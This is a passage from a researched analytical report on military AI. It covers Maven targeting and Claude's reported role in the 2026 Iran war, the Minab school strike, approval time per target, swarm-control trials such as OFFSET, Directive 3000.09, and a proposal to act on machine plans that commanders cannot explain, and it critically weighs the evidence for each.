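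### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure about Maven comes from Probasco's report, which states that the corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Some of the people interviewed had helped to build the system. The passage with the comparison gives no data or source and does not define "performance," which could mean targets per day, the time per target or the share of targets correctly identified. The Iraq cell also worked against a real enemy, while the corps worked in exercises that ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets. The claim is reasonable evidence that Maven saves a lot of clerical work, since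 staffs used to move data by hand between separate systems, but it is weak evidence for a hundredfold saving.

Later writers have stretched the figure further. Kahn and colleagues use it as evidence of a hundredfold cut in the time needed for accurate targeting, although the passage they cite compares numbers of staff. Tech Brew applies it to the war with Iran, saying that AI "apparently" cut a team of 2,000 to about 20. Probasco published the figure in 2024, so it can't describe a war that began in 2026.

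### What officials have confirmed about Iran

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, counts more than 13,500 US strikes in 38 days (*Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services*, 2026). Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled forces to strike more than 13,000 targets.

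The often-repeated rate of about a thousand potential targets a day comes from Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at a think tank. He gave it in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* and added that the military was striking the majority of them. The official totals don't fit this well, since they average about 355 strikes a day. Cooper said in a video reported by DefenseScoop on March 11 that US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, which puts the pace in the opening period at about 460 a day, still less than half of a thousand.

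Montgomery's figure may describe the busiest days, such as the first, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets. Or staffs may have processed a thousand targets a day, of which US forces struck about a third. That could mean people were rejecting many of the software's suggestions, which would be reassuring, or only that there were not enough aircraft and missiles to strike the whole list.

Officials have confirmed that the forces used Maven heavily, and have described its work in general terms. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said Maven can search intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. The Pentagon declined to give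 examples from Iran, so it is unclear whether any commander there used a machine-drafted course of action. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command, was more specific, telling lawmakers that AI tools quickly lowered the classification of secret intelligence so that drone operators could see it, according to National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*.

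Cooper has said that people always make the final decision on what to shoot. *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, in The Morung Express, quotes him repeating at a briefing in April that humans were "always in the loop." These statements establish who gives the order, but not how long that person looks at the target or what else they check.

The official claims about speed also need care. In one statement, Stanley said that Maven had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and the time to synchronize targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. Montgomery thought the next strike might follow in under four hours. The seconds probably refer to single steps, such as searching a database, because the whole cycle from finding a target to hitting it can't take both seconds and hours.

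Use of the language models grew much faster than use of the platform. Breaking Defense reports that classified use rose 89 percent from one month to the next, and that peak daily use of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, rose 4,425 percent. Daily use reached about 20 billion tokens at one point. Divided among the 50,000 users whom Stanley counts, that is 400,000 tokens each, or very roughly 300,000 words, which would take a person more than 20 hours to read. So the models must have processed most of this text without anyone reading it. That is their purpose, but it also means that nobody would have noticed most of the omissions.

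### What Claude did

Maven's language model at the start of the war was Anthropic's Claude, and press accounts differ on what it did. The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. Military Times reported that Claude itself ranked the targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. An unnamed source told CBS News that Claude mainly went through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarizing them and picking out what mattered.

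Some of the disagreement comes from treating Maven and Claude as one thing. Computer vision can propose a target and a ranking program can match it with a missile, while Claude only summarizes the reports about the site. The summary can still affect the ranking, because an officer who reads that an enemy headquarters moved into a building last week will probably move that building up the list. Drafting the legal justification would be more delicate, because a military lawyer who starts from a fluent argument for the strike may be anchored to it, like the War College team that started from Donovan's plan.

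The number of suggested targets has also grown in later accounts. The Post reported "hundreds", but *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* both give roughly 1,000. They may have confused the number that the system suggested with the number that US forces struck. The difference matters because, if the software suggested 400 of the 1,000 targets, people using older lists and methods chose most of them.

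xAI's model Grok may also have had a part. In a sworn statement, Stanley described Grok as one of four models capable of supporting national security work and said it had helped deliver more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. But CSIS writes that Anthropic had powered Maven's language-model functions up to that spring, and a Pentagon under secretary said the department had depended on a single AI vendor. Grok may have run in other software, or the 96 hours may have come late in the war. The Pentagon made the statement to help block a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data centers, so it had a reason to stress how much it needed Grok.

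Staffs will have little time to learn the faults of whichever model Maven uses next. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 requires forces to adopt new leading models within 30 days of release. A mistake that occurs once in 100 requests would probably show up in about 300 runs, which a staff could easily make in 30 days. But the staff would need another 300 runs for each different kind of request, and Maven's users make many kinds.

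### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and Iranian counts are higher. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified the target.

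The military's inquiry has not answered them publicly. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official said the failures behind the strike went back years. In October the Pentagon still called the inquiry ongoing, and The Straits Times reports that officials planned to hold the report back until after the November elections. The account below therefore relies on people who described the inquiry to journalists, mostly anonymously.

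Their accounts agree that the data were wrong. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the US targeting database still listed the site as military. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, an analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. The newspaper adds that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself.

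Accounts of the software's role are harder to reconcile. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites officials who told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report in which three sources said the targeting platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency."

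Both accounts could be true. The alert may have been a general reminder that the file was old, not a warning that the building had become a school. Suppose 400 of 1,000 targets carry such a reminder, and an analyst needs an hour to check each one. Checking them all would take 50 analysts a full eight-hour shift. A commander ordered to strike the next morning may decide that the old files are good enough. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also said that the order for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to finalize targets, and that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians.

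Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people who failed to keep the data up to date. They are probably right about where the error began, but that does not explain why nobody caught it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, which is what their experiment with the cadets measured. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine has given no warning. If staff assumed that Maven would flag a stale file, the second form fits Minab better, and staff who rarely follow wrong advice could still make that error.

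A UN-backed fact-finding mission has also examined the strike, along with one in Lamerd that killed 22 people. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes by launching indiscriminate attacks. The Hindustan Times report on the mission's findings mentions none about software.

After the strike, Palantir built tools that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to a source cited by Bloomberg. These could help with files that contradict each other, but they would not have found the 2019 note unless someone had also connected the system that held it.

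### How much time is left for judgment

A person who approves targets needs time to look for such faults. If several people share the work equally in 12-hour shifts, and each target needs one approval, then

minutes per target = approvers × 12 × 60 ÷ targets per day

At a thousand targets a day, 50 approvers would each have 36 minutes per target, and five would each have 3.6 minutes. The number of people who approved targets in the Iran campaign is not public. The table also covers other daily rates, the lowest of which is the campaign's average number of strikes. The highest comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Kane and Chaudhry cite the book as putting the program's pace at up to 5,000 targets in one day.

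| Targets a day | 5 approvers | 50 approvers |
|---|---|---|
| 355 | 10 minutes | 101 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.6 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 5,000 | 43 seconds | 7 minutes |

According to Probasco, Army leaders aimed even higher, hoping that units could make a thousand good decisions in one hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people divided the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

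These averages could be too low or too high. The table leaves out any work done before the war, which would add time. But a target may need approval from an analyst, a lawyer and a commander, and if the 50 people are divided evenly among these roles, each person has only about 12 minutes per target. Some targets are also much harder than others, and a missile launcher in an empty desert needs less thought than a building beside a school.

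More time helps only if the approver can use it to consult new information. At Minab, an officer who spent 36 minutes rereading the same database entry would still have seen the site listed as military. Military experts told Semafor that it was unclear whether anyone had requested a comparison of old and new satellite images, which might have revealed the walls and the new entrance. An officer could hardly have requested one and waited for the answer in 3.6 minutes, but in half an hour could at least have looked at a recent picture or searched for the school's website.

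A staff could also spend more time on the harder targets. Suppose five approvers must review 1,000 targets, and 900 are far from any civilians and have recent pictures. Reviewing those 900 at two minutes each takes 1,800 of the 3,600 minutes available, which leaves 18 minutes for each of the other 100. But this works only if the targets are sorted correctly, and a school that a database lists as part of a naval base may end up among the 900.

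### Thunderforge and other planning agents

Maven mainly deals with single targets, whereas Thunderforge is meant to help write whole campaign plans. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, runs the project with the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI supplies the agents and also makes Donovan, the assistant that guessed movement times in the War College's wargames.

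Tadross and Jonker (2026) explain the idea in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on Scale AI's blog. Military staffs now take two years to write plans that are often out of date by the time they are printed. Scale AI wants several agents with different tools to divide up the work and run thousands of simulations overnight to test the assumptions behind each course of action. The plan would then change as the situation does. If the agents do leave distance and fuel calculations to a simulator, that would fix Donovan's tendency to guess. But Tadross and Jonker write that the agents "will be designed to" run such simulations, so the post partly describes a planned product.

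They want commanders to stop reviewing every piece of data and supervise the machine's logic instead, which they call moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop." They argue that this makes the commander more of a strategist without giving up control. Whether commanders keep control depends on what the software removes before anyone looks, as with the ranked options in the DASH experiments. An agent might drop the ford plan overnight because a simulation wrongly assumed that the ford was flooded.

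Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page advertising an e-book, promises a 36 percent cut in planning time and "real-world results" from Thunderforge. The figure is the vendor's own, and the page does not explain how it was measured. A buyer would want to know whether it applies to the whole plan or to one step. If that step takes up a quarter of the work, the total saving is only 9 percent. A buyer would also need to know how long the same staff took on a similar plan without the agents, whether the time includes checking and correcting the output, and whether anyone compared the quality of the plans.

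The 36 percent saving is modest beside the multiples reported for CADET and the DASH tools, which may make it more believable. It could be what remains after people have done their share of the work. Such a saving is also small compared with the problem the company describes. It would cut two years of planning to about 15 months, while Tadross and Jonker warn that a war with China might not leave two days for planning.

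Officials have confirmed that such projects exist but have said little about their results. Stanley's testimony mentions an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative with European Command and a network of agents, one of the Pentagon's priority projects, that the Pacific command helps to lead. The department set a July 2026 deadline for initial demonstrations of the priority projects. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it missed the deadline and said nothing about their progress.

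In June 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reported on another agent tool and on continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. The speed in the title is a goal and, as with the DASH tools, it covers producing the options but not checking them.

More routine planning may benefit sooner. Stanley said in September that the Iran war had shown a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions in stock. This is mostly bookkeeping. If a plan uses 60 missiles a day from a stock of 3,000, the missiles run out after 50 days. If a program flags this shortfall, staff can confirm it by division.

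Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users, and NATO members took part in an exercise with it in 2023. Maven can show each user only what their role and clearance permit, so allies can share one map more easily. Tadross and Jonker write that China is reorganizing its forces around "command brains" meant to overwhelm slower opponents. They name no trial of such a system, and their company sells the answer they propose.

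### Who sets the limits on use

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether a supplier may restrict what the military does with its model. According to CSIS, the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "any lawful use" of Claude, while Anthropic wanted to keep terms restricting mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that the military should be free to use AI for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and the company sued, alleging unlawful retaliation. By about May the courts had given mixed rulings. Limits on military AI can thus come from a supplier's contract as well as from law and military orders. Each side has some leverage, since a supplier can refuse terms and a government can change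 suppliers. On May 1 the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. One of the newer suppliers, OpenAI, says its own agreement also limits use for autonomous lethal weapons, mass surveillance of Americans and high-stakes automated decisions.

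## The OFFSET trials, in which one person directed a swarm of robots

Maven's recommendations go to people, who can question them before anyone fires, but in the Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics program (OFFSET), DARPA tested sending a commander's orders straight to robots. The program began in 2017 and included six field experiments of increasing difficulty, the last at Fort Campbell, Tennessee (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, 2021). The goal was to let infantry units use swarms of more than 250 drones in towns (Steinquest, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, 2021).

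Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* As members of a team led by the contractor Raytheon BBN, they measured the workload of its two swarm commanders in the final experiment, in November 2021. The team had about 200 small aircraft and ground robots, priced at roughly $750 to $3,900 each, and could add simulated ones. The mix varied from shift to shift, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). One sample display shows 49 aircraft and 20 ground robots.

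The robots worked in a mock town the Army uses for training. Printed tags that a camera can read stood in for enemies, civilians, explosives and intelligence. Some tags had Bluetooth beacons that could "neutralize" a robot, which then had to stop its task until a simulated medic revived it. In a typical mission, the swarm searched the town for information, used it to locate an important target, and then tried to secure the target.

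### How an order reached a robot

The team did much of the planning before the robots left the launch area. They built a mission plan with planning software, tested it in simulation and divided it into phases. During the mission, the commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table, and started the phases one at a time or all together.

The commander could also give new orders, which the team called tactics. To have robots search a building from the outside, the commander pointed at it and chose "Surveil" from a menu. Other tactics were for cordoning off an area, exploring the inside of a building or following something.

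A program called the dispatcher then turned the tactic into instructions for particular vehicles. Unless the commander had named the vehicles, the dispatcher chose nearby ones with the right equipment. To surveil the outside of a building, it chose a set number of aircraft with forward-facing cameras and one with a downward-facing camera. Each vehicle planned its own route and reported its position, battery level and anything it found over a mobile-phone network. When an aircraft's battery ran low, another could take over without a new order. The commander could see which vehicles were on which task and end any task early, and a synthetic voice announced failures, such as "Surveil failed."

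The commander chose what to do and where, and the software chose the vehicles and the routes. Commanders also leave such details to human subordinates, but those subordinates contribute much more than route planning.

### What "secure the building" leaves out

Suppose a mill overlooks the road bridge in the river example, and the brigade's engineers are due on the bridge at 04:30 to remove explosives. A company commander tells a lieutenant to secure the mill. The lieutenant knows about the engineers and infers that she must prevent anyone from shooting at them from the mill's windows. If she is unsure whether to stay after the engineers finish, she can ask. If she finds a family sheltering in the cellar, she can object to an order to throw grenades into it. Under mission command, the company commander doesn't have to include any of this in the order.

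The commander of a swarm would have to build "secure" out of simpler tactics, such as searching the outside, exploring the rooms and setting up a cordon. Someone would also have to settle questions like these beforehand:

| Question | An answer that a machine can use |
|---|---|
| Which building? | Building 14, including the cellar and the shed |
| What counts as secure? | Robots have searched every room, and nobody has entered since |
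| Which robots? | Four aircraft outside, three ground robots inside, two aircraft in reserve |
| When? | Start at 04:00, finish the search by 04:30, stay until 06:00 |
| What if there are people inside? | Report them, keep five meters away, use no force |
| What if a door is shut? | Report it and watch the door |
| What if the radio link fails? | Finish the current room, then return to the south bank |

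Each answer is sensible but could still be wrong that night. If the engineers run 20 minutes late, the robots will leave at 06:00 while the engineers are still on the bridge. The lieutenant would stay because she knows why she is there. A programmer could replace "until 06:00" with "until the engineers leave," but only if they anticipated the delay.

In the OFFSET system, the commander could accept default values instead of writing out the whole table for every order, and could let the dispatcher choose the vehicles. This saves time, but whoever wrote the defaults has then made some of the decisions. A commander who has forgotten the five-meter rule will be surprised when the robots keep away from an armed man.

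A report of failure is also a poor substitute for an objection to the order. A commander who receives "Surveil failed" learns that the robots could not do as they were told, but robots that carry out a bad order will report success.

### How hard the commanders worked

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload mainly from a noise meter and wearable sensors that recorded measures such as heart-rate variability and posture. Separate neural networks turned the readings into estimates for thinking, listening, speaking and physical effort. The researchers estimated visual effort from a model of a supervision task. The software weighted the five estimates equally, updated the overall estimate every five seconds, and classed 60 or above as overload.

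Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 percent were in the overload range. At five seconds each, these add up to about 32 minutes out of 17 hours. Yet the abstract uses the word "frequently" for how often the commanders crossed the threshold. Adams explains in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that they did so "just for a few minutes at a time." If a typical overload period lasted three minutes, there were about 11, or one every hour and a half.

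The timing of the overload matters more than its total length. A shift includes quiet periods when robots are only flying to their search areas. If the 32 minutes all fell when robots ran into enemies, the commanders were overloaded just when good decisions mattered most, and an average over 17 hours would not show it. Researchers could check this by comparing the commanders' decisions during overload with those at other times.

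The 3.2 percent figure is also less exact than it looks. The neural networks came from an earlier experiment in which people supervised a simulated aircraft, and the team had no workload model of the Fort Campbell missions to check the estimates against. The visual estimate is the weakest because it comes from a fixed model, which does not adjust to what the commander sees. Visual work may be most of the workload for someone in a headset surrounded by icons and warnings. The true share of overload could therefore be higher or lower.

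Both commanders had helped to develop the system, and each spent three to eight hours a week using its interface. Their success is good evidence that a highly practiced person can direct a large swarm through such a mission, but much weaker evidence that an infantry officer with a week's training could. In a statement quoted in The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams called the work a first step, not "a final solution that shows everything is OK."

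Supervising many drones can be much easier when nobody is trying to stop them. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of people supervising the drones of the delivery company Wing, used the same threshold of 60, and overall workload stayed well below it in every condition. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), a review, notes that performance suffers when workload is very high, but also when it is very low, because people with too little to do lose track of what the robots are doing.

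### What failed, and how many people helped

The robots periodically lost contact because their network needed a clear line of sight to a base station, which the town's buildings often blocked. Extreme weather affected the hardware, so the robots sensed their surroundings differently from one shift to the next. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* examines how the vehicles got in one another's way, which kept some from completing their tactics. Mission plans divided the searches by region to reduce the risk of mid-air collisions.

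DARPA's scenario also neutralized large numbers of vehicles quickly. To keep the missions going, the team brought in a "mobile medic", a person who walked through the launch area reviving aircraft with a Bluetooth device. For safety, the medic had to wait until many aircraft had landed. Other people replaced batteries during the long shifts.

"One person" therefore refers only to the person giving the robots orders, and running the swarm took more people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the work into five roles, including a swarm operator, an engineer who looked after the health of the swarm, and support staff in the field. That team's swarm commander set the objectives and changed the plan during the mission, but did not direct the robots. If 100 robots need one commander and four helpers, the ratio is 20 robots to a person. This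 still requires far fewer people than one pilot per drone, but an army that planned for 100 robots per person would not have enough staff.

### How many robots one person can direct

A simple estimate of this number, known as fan-out, depends on how long a robot can work usefully without attention (neglect time) and how long the person needs to deal with it when it needs attention (interaction time).

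robots per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the formula gives 300 ÷ 30 + 1 = 11 robots. The operator has time to attend to ten others before the first needs attention again.

Commanding robots in groups could raise the number one operator can handle from 11 to nearly 100. If an order to nine robots takes no longer than an order to one, and each group can go 5 minutes without attention, the operator can handle 11 groups, or 99 robots. But suppose each robot still runs into trouble once every 5 minutes, at different times, and only the operator can sort it out. Each group then needs help about every 33 seconds, and the formula gives 33 ÷ 30 + 1, or about two groups, which is roughly 19 robots.

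Most of the gain therefore comes from software that handles individual robots' problems. The OFFSET system did some of this by replacing aircraft with low batteries and sending neutralized ones home. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a method that goes further and was tested at an earlier OFFSET trial. The user marks areas of interest on a tablet, and the robots exchange data to divide the search among themselves. The paper argues that this spares the operator from managing each robot, but it leaves measuring mental load to later work.

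Surprises shorten neglect time, and a bad radio link lengthens interaction time because the operator has to repeat orders or work out where a robot has gone. If neglect time falls to 2 minutes and interaction time rises to 1 minute, fan-out drops from 11 groups to 3.

The formula also assumes that robots need help one at a time. If all 11 raise an alarm at once, the last one waits 5 minutes (10 × 30 seconds), even though the operator could handle them comfortably on average. An enemy can cause this by letting the swarm come close before opening fire. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) reports that workload can stay high after a swarm shrinks, so losing robots may not relieve the operator immediately.

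If jamming is complete, the operator can do nothing, and the robots follow whatever instruction they have for losing contact. Suppose armed drones have orders to attack vehicles on the road north of the bridge from 04:00. The 2nd Battalion arrives early by that road, and the brigade cancels the attack. If the drones are set to carry on without contact, the jammed ones will miss the cancellation and attack the battalion. If they are set to fly home, the enemy can send the whole swarm away by switching on a jammer. A human patrol that loses its radio faces the same choice, but it can recognize the battalion's vehicles and work out that the order no longer makes sense.

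### Directing swarms in plain language

The commanders at Fort Campbell used hand controllers and menus. In 2026 the Pentagon set out to replace menus with ordinary language. On January 13 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Navy and a Pentagon group for autonomous warfare opened a competition worth up to $100 million for the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes it as software that lets one operator direct many kinds of unmanned vehicles by voice, text or touch. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the autonomous warfare group, wanted commanders to state their desired effects, limits, timing and priorities "through plain language."

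According to Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), two companies selected for the competition included an open-source OpenAI model in their bids. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter said the model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, handle weapons or have any authority over targets. One bid assigned control of the drones to another company's software.

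Limiting the model to translation keeps it from firing weapons, but translating an order can still require judgment. Turning "secure the mill" into instructions requires the answers in the table, including whether the robots may use force on people inside. If the commander didn't say, the answer comes from the model or from a default. Even a plainer order can be ambiguous. "Send two drones to watch the ford and the bridge" could mean two drones in total or two at each place. A human operator would probably ask which was meant, and the model should too, but language models often answer confidently instead of asking. They can also leave out a condition such as "stay off the east bank," as they often did in *MA-Bench*.

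Speech could still help a great deal. If the operator spent all 30 seconds of attention on menus, and a spoken order took 10 seconds, fan-out would rise from 11 to 31. But if the operator then spent 15 seconds checking the translated order on a map, fan-out would rise only to 13. As in the DASH experiments, checking takes up most of the time the software saves. In practice the gain would be smaller still, because the operator needs part of the 30 seconds to find out what has happened, and speaking orders doesn't shorten that part.

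The contest may show how large the gain is. Companies go through increasingly difficult rounds with live tests, and those that fail a round drop out. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays a November 19 Pentagon statement that the program has advanced. In the statement, an official describes software that cuts operators' workload, but there are no measurements, and the Pentagon plans to publish results only when the competition ends. Useful results would include how often the software misunderstood an order, how often the operator noticed, and how jamming affected both rates.

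TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* casts doubt on whether swarms are ready for combat. Many public displays, such as light shows, use preprogrammed routes and would break down under electronic attack. Jamming and limited bandwidth make it difficult for many drones to cooperate, however the orders are given. A language interface can't fix this, though it might help indirectly if it lets a commander give fuller orders before contact is lost. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the Pentagon still plans to have a separate Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027.

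### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The rules below come from its January 2023 version, Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. If the Pentagon met that deadline, a newer version has replaced these rules. The memorandum was meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment.

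Under the 2023 text, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

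Plain-language orders could easily cross this line. An operator who orders "Attack the six tanks at the crossroads" has selected a specific group of targets, but the directive does not accept "Attack any tank on the road" as a selection by the operator, because it gives only a type of target. A swarm designed to carry out the second kind of order is an autonomous weapon, even if its operators normally give only the first kind.

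Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces field them. The main exceptions are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or other vehicles against objects such as missiles, and weapons that use only certain non-lethal means. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. All weapons the directive covers must go through realistic testing. Their controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's state and let operators switch functions off.

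A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request more input from the operator. A jammed drone can't contact the operator, so it has to stop. In the river example, this rule would protect the 2nd Battalion only if someone had set limits that excluded its route or its arrival time. Otherwise, the drones that missed the cancellation would still be attacking within the intended time and area.

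The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not seem to cover software that only proposes plans. It also excludes unarmed vehicles, so it would not cover an orchestrator that directs only camera drones, but it would probably cover the same software in an armed swarm. A program that drafts the ford plan for a brigade staff needs none of the directive's reviews, even if the plan sends hundreds of people into combat. The officers who order the use of autonomous weapons under such a plan must still follow the law of war, and the Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive quotes, hold personnel responsible for the use of AI in general.

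CSIS argues that this boundary is out of date and that the software linking the steps from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system. The argument is strongest for software whose output goes almost directly to a weapon. If an operator has 43 seconds to approve a target, the program that chose it has more influence over the strike than the missile's guidance does. The argument is weaker for a course of action that a staff spends hours examining. A rule that covered every program with some influence on an attack would also cover weather forecasts and fuel tables. A more workable test would be how much time and information people have between the software's output and the use of force, though it would be hard to enforce, because a commander in a hurry can shorten that time without changing the software.

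## A proposal to act on plans that commanders cannot explain

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) propose that commanders act on some machine-made plans without understanding them, as long as several independent programs agree. Hill teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair is an artillery specialist at Army Cyber Command. Officers who have hours to examine a plan can reject it if they can tell whether it is good, but Hill and Blair expect that officers often won't be able to tell with the best machine plans. Hill had raised the problem years earlier at a War College conference, where a participant asked when officers should stop trying to understand a machine and "hit the I-believe button," according to Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War*.

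Their argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will find better strategies than people do in some complex fields, because it can detect faint patterns in huge amounts of data and practice without copying human habits.
2. The more original a strategy is, the harder it is for a commander to grasp immediately.
3. Any explanation that arrives in time to be useful will be incomplete or false.
4. Trust must therefore come from checking what the programs produce, not from understanding their reasons.

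Hill and Blair add that a commander who rejects such plans may lose to an enemy who accepts them.

Hill and Blair borrow their two checks from field artillery. Before a battery fires, people calculate the aim independently, and the mission goes ahead only if their results match within a set tolerance. Similarly, in what Hill and Blair call calibration by consensus, several AI systems with different algorithms or training data would work on the same military problem, and a plan would reach the commander only if their answers converged. In the second check, calibration by disagreement, conflicting answers would prompt people to look for bad data or a hidden bias. This check is modelled on adjustment of fire, in which gunners expect the first rounds to miss, observe where they land and correct the aim.

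### From games to war

The evidence that machines will plan better than people comes mostly from games. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and surpassed the best humans within hours. AlphaStar, from the same company, mastered StarCraft II, which is closer to war because players can't see the whole map. But these games have fixed rules, and the programs could play as many practice games as they needed, each with a clear result. An army has only a few past campaigns to learn from, against enemies who have since changed their weapons and methods. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) makes the related argument that commercial AI depends on orderly institutions that war may not provide.

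DARPA's SCEPTER program aims to supply the missing practice games. Its manager, Aaron Kofford, called chess "well-bounded" and said it was still unclear whether the program's idea could work at all, according to Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* (2023). One contractor combines machine learning with experts' rules of thumb. Another has experts draw flowcharts of what could happen next, one of which contains almost a thousand events. A third, BAE Systems, builds simplified copies of the military's simulators because the originals are too slow to run millions of practice battles.

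DARPA's *SCEPTER*, the program's web page, describes a goal of running simulations 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time, with up to 10,000 simulated actors. At that rate, software could simulate the seven-hour river battle between 11,000 and 114,000 times in one eight-hour night. But it would be training on the simplified copy, and BAE's scientist acknowledged that experts have to judge which details to leave out. If they leave out the soft riverbed at the ford, the software will learn to send the whole division across it.

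An unusual plan that keeps winning in a simulator may only be exploiting a flaw in the simulator, whereas an unusual move that keeps winning at Go is a good move, because the program practices on the real game. Suppose a program tests 1,000 unconventional plans, of which ten would work in a real battle, and recommends those that win in the simulator. If 90 percent of the good plans win there, along with 5 percent of the bad ones, the program will recommend nine good plans and about 50 bad ones. Only about 15 percent of its surprising recommendations would work, and a commander who can't follow the reasoning behind any of them can't tell which ones those are.

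Hill and Blair's historical example has a similar weakness. In 1863 General Ulysses S. Grant marched his Union army away from its supply depots and between two enemy forces to attack the city of Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William T. Sherman thought the plan reckless, but Vicksburg fell. People remember the campaign because it worked. To estimate how often plans that alarm experienced officers are brilliant, one would also have to count those that ended in disaster.

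### Whether an original plan has to be obscure

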